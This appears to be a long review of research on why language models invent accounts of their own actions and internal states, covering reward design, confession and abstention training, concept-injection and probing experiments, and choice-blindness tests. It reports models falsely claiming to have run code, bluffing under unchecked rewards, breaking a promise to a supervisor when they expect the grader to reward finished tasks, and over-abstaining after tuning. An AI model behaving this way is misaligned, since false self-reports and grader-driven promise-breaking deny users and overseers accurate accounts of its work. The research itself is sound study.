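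But post-training made the models worse at questions whose context lacks a key detail, with a sharp drop during the supervised stage. Of the questions in the collection, these are the most similar to asking an agent about a tool result that never arrived. The researchers suspect the training examples included few such prompts. If so, the problem would come from a lack of practice and could arise even if no rater preferred made-up answers.

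### Rewards for the result alone

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explains. This is the same rule as in exams, but here the score directly changes the model's weights. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that such a reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is, so "definitely 312" and "possibly 312" get the same score.

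In the Tülu 3 series, reinforcement learning was the stage that made models worse at abstaining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable math problems before reinforcement learning and 8% afterward. *AbstentionBench* also found that models tuned for reasoning often made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it. These models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought than in their final answers.

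Rewarding results can also encourage false accounts of how the model got them, though the reason is less obvious. In a common form of this training, a model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm reinforces each response by its reward minus the group's average. Suppose five of eight responses give the correct figure and earn 1, while the other three earn 0. The average is 0.625, so the algorithm strengthens each correct response by 0.375 and weakens each wrong one by 0.625. It adjusts the whole response, so it also strengthens any false sentence in a correct response, such as "I checked this with a program."

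If all eight responses contain the false sentence, the effects cancel, because 5 × 0.375 equals 3 × 0.625. A reward for results therefore neither favors nor discourages false accounts in itself, but any false sentence that happens to appear more often in successful runs will spread. Rewarding results also does little to make models candid. Anthropic reports that with this kind of training, the share of hints that Claude acknowledged in its reasoning leveled off at 28% on one evaluation and 20% on another.

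The pressure is stronger when the reward gives points for a claim that nobody verifies. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) built rewards like this for small models. In one setting, a model had to say whether a short program was correct. If it answered BUGGY, it had to supply an input that made the program fail, and it earned r points if the input worked. If it answered CORRECT, it earned b points without any check, even if it was bluffing about a buggy program.

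If the model finds a working input with probability p, an honest attempt earns an average reward of p × r, while a bluff earns b. One of the coding models started with p = 0.735, so with b = 1 the honest attempt earns more only if r is above about 1.36. The results mostly matched this comparison across two coding models, four versions of a logic task and a set of grade-school math problems. In every run with pr/b above 1, the model was still giving the honest verdict more than 20% of the time at the end. In runs below 1, that rate usually fell to 20% or less, unless the model improved at finding proofs quickly enough for honesty to earn more than bluffing.

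To show that the check itself mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced it with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The lottery's rate equaled the model's initial success rate, so the two rewards had the same expected value at the start. On one logic task with pr/b = 0.95, all four models trained with the real check became less honest at first but recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed. On the same task, a probe built before the training could still read the correct answer from a collapsed model's activations. That model was still computing the correct answer but had learned to write something else, which is a different problem from filling a gap.

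Bottman and Oblomkov set up these rewards deliberately, and the unchecked claims in their experiments were about programs and puzzles. A claim such as "I ran the code" is similarly unchecked if the grader sees only the reply. Applying their results to a model's false accounts of its own past is still an inference, though it requires less extrapolation than applying results from quiz scores.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, offer indirect support from a much larger model. They made two copies each of an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks.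 Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected a grader to reward. But the promise was still in the model's context, and its chain of thought often made the choice to break it explicit. The results are therefore evidence about knowingly breaking a promise, and offer little evidence about how models explain events they have no record of.

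### When the reasoning is gone

After documenting o3's invented laptop, Transluce suggested that another cause may be that a model's reasoning is removed after each turn. The model then has to reconstruct what it did from what is left, and it may never have been trained to say that the record is gone. If this hypothesis is right, the missing reasoning explains why the model lacks the information, and the training pressures explain why it makes up an answer instead of saying so.

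*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) reports that the history of a long session contains more reasoning than answers, so removing the reasoning deletes a lot of text. The paper also describes a line of research that tests long sessions only with the full history present, which can't show what happens when some of it is missing.

Transluce's hypothesis is a conjecture. It fits the finding that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models did. But OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to reason through reinforcement learning, so that training could explain the difference instead. The hypothesis also can't explain a false claim that a model makes in the same turn as its reasoning, before any of that reasoning has been deleted. An experimenter could test the hypothesis without training a new model by putting the deleted reasoning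 back.

### Paying for the admission

Developers can also reward admissions directly. In an OpenAI experiment summarized in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess. Part of the time, the model earned its usual reward for a good response. The rest of the time, the team asked for a confession after the response. The model had to list the instructions it was supposed to follow and say how well it had followed each one, and a reward model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy.

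Across five tests for hallucination, the results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions described hallucinations that hadn't happened. These false confessions are also ungrounded accounts of the model's own behavior, so the training had replaced some invented successes with invented failures.

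Confession works only for errors that the model can recognize. The agent that unknowingly totaled only half of the revenue table would list "report the total revenue" among its instructions and wrongly say that it had complied. A reward model that sees the same half of the table could not correct the error either. Training models to confess should help most with gaps they can detect, such as a timeout or a refused request.

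Another approach is to reward the model for answering "I don't know", so that no confession is needed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce hallucinations in two small models without a severe loss of accuracy. According to *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a model to refuse unanswerable questions didn't hurt its performance on other tasks. But in longer answers, models also learned to avoid errors by including less information.

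Caution has made other models much less useful. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers had tuned to abstain. The model declined 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7% before the tuning, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. A model like this would probably invent fewer stories about its past simply because it answers fewer questions overall.

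### An experiment that would separate the causes

Released models have gone through all these stages, so comparing them can't show which stage matters. An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one suspected cause at a time, could show this. Experimenters would train several versions of a single pretrained model, ask each version the same questions about missing tool results and deleted reasoning, and compare its answers with a complete log.

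| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Test the model before any post-training | It already invents accounts about as often as the finished model |
| Scoring that favors guesses | Give partial credit for abstaining during reinforcement learning | Fewer invented accounts |
| Reward models that dislike hedging | Remove that dislike from the reward model | Fewer invented accounts |
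| No check on the account | Pay for accounts that match the log | Fewer invented accounts than with a lottery that pays the same at the start |
| Discarded reasoning | Restore the earlier reasoning | Fewer invented accounts of that reasoning |

Tools for some of these changes already exist. Fein and colleagues reduced their reward models' bias against hedging by removing one direction from the activations, without retraining. Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery separates the effect of checking an account from the effect of rewarding it. Without that control, a drop in invented accounts might only mean the model had learned to write whatever kind of account is rewarded.

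The experimenters would also need to ask about events that are still in the context. Otherwise a version that answers "I have no record" to everything would get a perfect score. They would also need to combine some of the changes, because Transluce's hypothesis is about two causes acting together. They could train one version with its earlier reasoning kept and another with it discarded, then test both with and without the reasoning. If both versions invent accounts whenever the reasoning is missing, the missing record is the more likely trigger. If the version trained without its reasoning has learned to say that the record is gone, practice working without the record matters more, and developers could provide that practice without keeping every token.

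## Changing a model's activations to test what it says about itself, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can test a single account that a finished model gives of itself by changing the activations the account is supposed to describe and seeing whether the account changes too. This is a more direct test than retraining the model several times, which would show where invented accounts come from.

An experimenter who has just added the pattern for "bread" to a model's activations has a record to compare with what the model says it is thinking about. Gazzaniga similarly knew about the snow scene because he had shown it to the patient. Conversation alone provides no such record, so if a model says it is thinking about bread, it may only be imitating how people describe their thoughts.

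### Two methods of addition

In 2025 Anthropic researchers compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers with how it said it had added them. They drew an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to an output and how strongly. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and got an answer ending in 5, as if from a memorized table. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes.

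A model learns to add by adjusting its weights until it predicts sums correctly, but it learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text. The researchers point out that because these processes are different, the explanation may not describe the calculation. The charging-point agent that claimed to have added column by column could easily have been wrong for the same reason.

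An attribution graph is an approximation and can miss part of a computation, so the researchers also changed the features to check their role. In one text, the model had to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 to predict the year of a publication. When the researchers replaced the feature for that sum with the feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They did not test whether changing the features also changed the model's explanation of its method.

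### A familiar name

The same researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that help prevent made-up answers. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to the model, so when a user asks which sport he plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "basketball", because features for familiar names and known answers suppress the default ones. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

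But a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous one that he didn't write. The known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research showing that people's sense of what they have memorized can also come from familiarity rather than from the memory itself.

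This looks like the failed check in two-factor accounts of confabulation. Those accounts infer the failed check from the false answer, which is circular. The researchers avoided this by strengthening or weakening the check and observing how the answer changed. Their explanation is still incomplete, because strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity.

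The experiments also concerned facts about other people, not the model's own past. A familiar kind of question, such as "How did you calculate this?", might suppress the "can't answer" features in the same way, but that is a guess.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey tested whether models can report on their own activations by changing those activations. Lindsey's criteria for introspection are that the report is accurate, that it depends on the state it describes, that this causal influence stays inside the network, and that the model registered the state as its own before or while reporting it.

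The fourth criterion is needed because a model can make a true statement about its state, caused by that state, without recognizing anything about itself. Suppose someone stimulates the pattern for "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as it would anyway, and then write "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, since making "love" more likely doesn't explain a yes to that question. Lindsey acknowledges that this is still only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

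The method, concept injection, starts by finding the pattern for a word. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average of the same recording for other words. The difference is a vector v, a list of numbers that represents what is specific to bread. During the test, the experimenter adds this vector to the model's activations h at one layer:

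h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and would do so in half of the trials. They then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

A second model judged the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. If the order did not matter, the tested model could infer the concept from its own text, for example from repeated mentions of bread. One reply from Claude Opus 4.1 did not count because it first denied detecting anything, then used the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, called this odd and changed its answer to yes.

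Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. In this setting, a claim to detect a thought was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected. Some denials were visibly wrong. After an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections produced garbled text.

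Even the successful replies contained claims that nobody could check, such as the model's description of one injected concept as "overly intense". Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and identified the concept, and warns that the rest of the replies may be confabulated.

A model might say yes only so that it can go on to talk about the concept. To test this, Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. The detection rate in 50 trials was 18%, about the same as before. The rate was much lower when Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 replies then suggested that it had recognized the injected concept.

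Base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and none identified injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar result with the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one.

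That study also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. After supervised training on example responses, the model reported injections 11.5 percentage points more often when there were none than when they were real. After preference training, it reported them 9.8 points more often when they were real. When the researchers ran the preference training themselves, the model learned to tell the difference from the normal pairs of better and worse responses, but not from the better responses alone or from pairs with the preferences reversed. Here preference training made a model's claims about itself depend more on the facts, though it may reward complete stories in some other settings.

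### A word the model did not choose

Concept injection is artificial, because nobody adds vectors to a model's activations in ordinary use. Prefills, in which someone else places text in a model's reply as if the model had written it, are more common. Lindsey used them to create a situation much like the choice blindness experiments, in which people explained choices they had never made.

Lindsey showed each model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident, and Opus 4.1 apologized for it.

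A model could reach this correct answer in two ways that look the same in the conversation. It could reread the sentence and work out that "bread" was an unlikely response, as any outside reader could, or it could use its activations from before the reply, when the network had already computed which words were likely to come next.

To separate them, Lindsey ran the test again and added the pattern for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the planted word, without changing the text. Opus 4.1 was then more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason the word had come to mind. In one example with a different word, the reason was plausible and stated confidently. In the "bread" example, the model noticed that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it.

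Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and planted words and measured how often the model called the word an accident. Several controls narrowed down the cause:

- Adding the pattern for some other random word at the sentence showed whether any disturbance would make the model accept the planted word. The match between the injected concept and the word turned out to matter.
- Adding the "bread" pattern after the planted word, during the question about whether it was an accident, did not have a similar effect. The model therefore wasn't just agreeing because bread was on its mind when it answered.
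- Asking the model to copy out the sentence showed whether the injection had overwritten what it read. It could still copy the text.

The results show that the model's judgment about whether it meant a word depends partly on activations from before that word, as the architecture allows. The injected pattern is a reasonable imitation of an intention because Lindsey had recorded it when the model was about to talk about the word.

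The model invented its reason for saying "bread". The sentence had not prompted the word, and the model had not chosen it. But the reply also included a judgment based on internal evidence, which Lindsey had falsified. A model can therefore check its internal evidence correctly and still accept a false explanation if someone has altered that evidence.

This effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the network and absent at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow abilities to observe their own activity rather than one general ability. For example, a model that can recognize a planted word may be unable to report how it added two numbers.

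Models might also make mistakes when an application deletes their earlier reasoning. In the charging-point example, if nothing in the shortened text made 312 likely, the model could disown a number it had written. Lindsey did not test this, but someone could by removing the reasoning and asking the model whether the number was an accident.

Lindsey also tested whether models could keep an injected concept separate from the text they were reading. In each test, Lindsey added a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations as it read an unrelated sentence, then asked either for the word the model was thinking about or for an exact copy of the sentence. All the Claude models did both correctly more often than chance. The Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately, so this ability may not be reliable in ordinary conversation.

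### Something is wrong, but what?

Critics mostly accept that some models respond to injections, but they disagree about what the models are detecting. The simplest alternative explanation is that an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.

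Small models did worse on a similar test. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how much an injection raised the score of "Yes" over "No" on a question about the injection and on a control question. A model that detects injections should show a large shift only on the first question. In small open models, stronger injections increased the general bias toward "Yes" but not the sensitivity to the injection. The researchers therefore switched to tests that this bias can't affect.

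Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

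Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Their other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept the experimenters had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

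Three further experiments support this separation:

- Before asking the question, they replaced the model's "Ok" with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread". This helped the model identify the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection.
- When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before. But it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
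- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words on average for one of the layers tested, as if the injection needed time to push the model away from "apple".

The controls also weaken the evidence that the model detects injected thoughts. With one setting, Qwen said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at the same layers, so a tendency to agree with strange claims probably explains only part of the effect. At many other layers, however, a model with an injected thought was as likely to report that another model had received one as to report that it had received one itself.

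Lederman and Mahowald originally took the difference in detection rates between asking a model about itself and asking it about another model, at certain layers, as evidence that models have direct access to their own states, but they later lost confidence in this. The question about another model used a longer prompt, and when they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate fell too. A shorter question about another model brought back some of the difference, but the results depended so heavily on wording that Lederman and Mahowald no longer relied on them.

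Other evidence suggests that a model can retain some information about an injected concept even when it denies detecting one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into a Qwen-32B model's earlier context. The model normally denied detecting anything, but signs of detection appeared in its middle layers and weakened toward the final ones. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

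With the document, the concept the model recovered also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61 without it. Perfect identification would require log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that an earlier injection can make a concept more likely to come up even if the model doesn't recognize it as injected. So this measurement shows that information about the concept remains, but not how the model uses it.

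### How a model comes to say yes

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that detect an injection. It found "gate" features in later layers that promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Earlier layers contain a very large number of weaker features, called evidence carriers, that each respond to certain kinds of disturbance. When enough of them suppress the gates, the model answers "Yes".

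This resembles the default "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since in both cases the model gives a negative answer unless other features suppress that answer. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into runs with no injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

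They also tested whether injections only push the model in a single "yes" direction. If so, a vector that made the model report an injection should stop working when reversed. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between them. For 23.3% of these pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, although one direction accounted for part of the variation between concepts.

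Detection and identification again depended on largely different parts of the network. The study also found that the model's denials hide some of its ability. Removing a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's claim that it can't observe its own states may therefore be a trained response.

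Singh and colleagues argue that none of this establishes introspection in the strong sense. They added a "gaslight" condition to the usual trials with and without injections. In it, the prompt pushed the model toward a concept without any direct change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when instructed to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. The models may therefore detect anything unusual, whatever caused it.

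Singh and colleagues also require more than detection, namely evidence that the model represents its own states as states, which even perfect performance on their test wouldn't provide. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold. Its report would be accurate and caused by the alteration, but few people would call that introspection. The studies Singh and colleagues criticize mostly define introspection by what a model can do, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

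A general ability to notice that something is odd would still help a model avoid inventing explanations. The model would be right to disown a planted word even if it couldn't tell where the word came from. But noticing something odd doesn't identify the cause, and when the models in these experiments had to name one, they often said "apple".

### Reading the source of an answer from outside

Researchers can also look for signs of where an answer came from without relying on the model's own report. For example, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the weights.

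They started with Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could recall a particular name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to supply it from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. They recorded the activations as the model began its answer and trained a classifier on them. Its main version first blends the activations h_ℓ from all layers, with a learned weight α_ℓ for each, and then computes a probability:

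p = σ(w · Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

Here p is the probability that the answer came from the weights, w and b are numbers the classifier learns, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The team tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores below are either accuracy or macro-F1, which averages performance on the two sources so that a classifier can't score well by always choosing the more common one.

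| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| New passages of the same kind | 0.91 to 0.92 (macro-F1) |
| Reading questions the model couldn't answer without the passage | 0.92 to 0.996 (accuracy) |
| Factual questions with no passage | 0.96 to 0.996 (accuracy) |
| Passages that contradict what the model knows | 0.77 to 0.81 (macro-F1) |

A more complex classifier, using the activations at the end of the name instead of the start of the answer, scored 0.96 on the first test. But a classifier given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so some of the performance probably comes from the kinds of passages involved.

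The two highest rows of scores are also less impressive than they look, because all the answers in the second row came from the context and all those in the third from the weights. A classifier could therefore do well by checking whether there was a passage. To rule this out, Brink and colleagues added irrelevant passages to questions the model could already answer. The classifier still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights. In a harder test, where the irrelevant passage happened to contain the correct answer, its score fell to 0.72 and that of the more complex classifier fell to 0.54, close to guessing.

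There is also causal evidence that models have separate components for reading answers from the context. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identified a small set of attention components that copy an answer from a passage. Disabling them reduced accuracy on one set of reading questions from 0.84 to 0.12. This makes it more plausible that a classifier could detect real differences in how the network produces an answer.

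This doesn't mean the model can report those differences. An earlier study asked models to predict, from examples, how strongly they relied on their own knowledge or on contradictory text, and took their success as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task using only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". When sorting cases into three groups, the classifiers scored between 0.48 and 0.57, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for the models. The models could therefore have succeeded by guessing from the names, without using information about their own activations.

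For an agent, a classifier of this kind could serve as a warning. If the agent wrote that the council's count had confirmed its figure, and the classifier indicated that the claim came from the weights, a developer would know to check the log, since only the context could contain the council's reply. But Brink and colleagues trained their classifier on short factual answers, and they report that it struggles when an answer has no clear name to focus on. Each model also needs its own classifier. (Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, don't limit the answer to two choices.)

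Knowing whether an answer came from the context or from the model's own knowledge doesn't show that the answer is right. When a model needed its own knowledge but relied on an irrelevant passage, its error rate rose by up to about 70%, but it still made many errors when it used the right source. The agent that totaled half of a revenue table would probably pass the test, because its figure came from the context.

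## Memory and self-knowledge tests from psychology given to models in 2026

If someone tells a language model to pick one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE", the model will later name an option and give a reason for picking it, although it never picked one. Shkolnikov (2026) played this game with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The game shows how a model's memory differs from a person's. Other researchers gave models versions of tests that psychologists use on people.

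### A secret choice with nothing behind it

A person who picks a number in secret can remember it until someone asks. When a model reaches "DONE", its activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, which are the same in every game. Suppose the model answers 3 in one game and 7 in the next. The games were identical until the sampling routine drew the answer, so the model can't have been holding a 3 in one and a 7 in the other.

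Even if the model answered 7 every time, that wouldn't prove it had chosen 7 before being asked, because it computes its answer from text that now includes the question. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice, or a later reason for it, as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed.

The experiment gave the models ten numbered options, each with a two-digit value. The test software wrote "DONE" on the model's behalf and scripted the answers to a few yes/no questions, so every game had identical text. It then asked which option the model had chosen and measured the probability of each answer. The answers ranged over all ten options.

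By contrast, the models kept a secret choice very reliably when the context contained one. If the instructions said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the model gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov drew an option from the model's own probabilities and added it to the text, the model later favored that option about 99% of the time.

The models' explanations also depended on what was in the text. Once an option appeared in the conversation, the models gave reasons for it. In another version, the instructions also gave a reason, that option 8 was even-numbered, and the models repeated it. This suggests that they can report a real reason when the context contains one. But a model could easily say that 8 is even without being told, so a reason nobody would guess would have made a stronger test.

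The game can't show how often models would invent a choice if they could answer freely. The model was asked for only the option's number and had to begin its explanation with "I chose index N because", so it had no way to say that it hadn't chosen anything.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a more general argument. Suppose a model is hosting a game of Hangman, and both CAKE and GAME still fit everything it has told the player. The player guesses K. If the word is CAKE, the model has to fill in a letter, and if it is GAME, the model has to report a miss. But a model that sees only the public conversation draws its reply from

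P(reply | conversation so far, guess)

This is the same in both cases, because the secret isn't in the conversation, so the reply can't be reliably right for both words. (The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that played CAKE in every game would be consistent, but not much of an opponent.)

To test this, the team stopped Hangman games partway and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others whether the word was another candidate that still fit. A consistent host says yes only to the word it revealed. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, and so did models with several existing memory systems. They also failed when playing a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. This matters more than failing at Hangman because a student could spend the whole exercise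 narrowing down an illness that the model had never settled on.

Adding a private memory that the model updates on every turn restored consistency. Baldelli and colleagues also point out that keeping all of a model's hidden reasoning is enough in principle, though it takes a lot of compute. The result is relevant to Transluce's suggestion that o3 invented a past because the application had discarded its reasoning. A kept record lets a model stay consistent about a secret, but Baldelli and colleagues didn't test whether it also stops false claims such as having run code on a laptop.

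### Choice blindness with text instead of faces

The people who defended faces they had rejected had at least made a choice, but they could no longer see what they had chosen. Wu (2026) repeated that experiment on people and models in *Aligning to Illusions*, using pairs of AI replies from a public dataset for training reward models.

Fifty people each picked the better reply in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. They objected in 18 of these 200 cases, or 9%, close to the 13% in the original study with faces.

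That doesn't mean they invented reasons in the other 91%. Language models sorted the written reasons by which of the two replies they described, with some checking by hand:

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the reply they had selected | 9% |
| Described the reply they had really selected | 34.5% |
| Described the reply they had rejected | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

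Only about a fifth of the answers clearly defended text the person had turned down. In more than a third, people still wrote about their real choice. Nine people objected to none of their four swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterward. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants had also noticed the trick without objecting at the time.

Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies. Each model picked the better reply and gave its reasons. If it had picked B, the next message said, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger. A control used the same wording but named the reply the model had picked. In a third version, the message named the model's actual choice but said the other reply was much better and the model should reconsider.

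Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one early trial, DeepSeek-V3 called reply A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after the false statement.

Social pressure worked much better; the median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models with usable data. The other two models' data were unusable because an error in the first run had mixed the pressure with the false statement. Giving in doesn't mean a model is wrong about its past, since it can report its first choice correctly and still change its mind. But the comparison shows that a model can reject a false account of its preference and then abandon that preference when someone disagrees.

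The models had a large advantage over the people because both replies, the model's choice, and its reasons were still in the context, so a model could catch the false statement by rereading. A rate of 1.5% is therefore about what we should expect, and we can learn little from it about self-knowledge. The 33% rate is harder to excuse than the human result, since that model could reread the evidence.

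Wu also ran a version in which the model's first message gave its choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all of them. Wu concludes that some models catch the error by comparing it with their earlier text, without really monitoring themselves.

But the letter of the chosen reply was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 always had the information it needed to object. Its failures look more like going along with the question than a gap in memory. To match the human experiment, Wu would have had to change the letter as well. Lindsey's prefill experiment made a similar change, and the model's earlier activations affected the result.

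How often a model changes an earlier answer can also depend on whether the conversation presents that answer as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to stick with its first answer when it can see that answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from a different model. In that case, the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

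### A word swapped while the model is writing

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' replies while the models were writing them. Nineteen open models answered simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. With 100 questions and 101 replacements, each model had 10,100 trials.

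Three of the nineteen models also served as judges and rated the replies by majority vote. A reply could show several of these reactions at once:

| Reaction | Lowest and highest rate among the models |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word | 62% to 97% |
| Still gave the right answer | 12% to 48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1% to 46% |
| Said that a word had been replaced | 0% to 1.3% |

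Sometimes a model corrected the error without explaining it. Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" and then changed it to "Canberra". Across all models, fewer than one reply in a thousand said that a word had been replaced.

When the models did explain the odd word, they usually gave an innocent cause. One Qwen model apologized for "rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B said it had included the word to be playful. Both gave false reasons for a word they hadn't chosen, much as the choice blindness participants explained choosing faces they hadn't chosen. Another Qwen model blamed the user for typing "doormat", although the user's question was still in the context and didn't contain that word.

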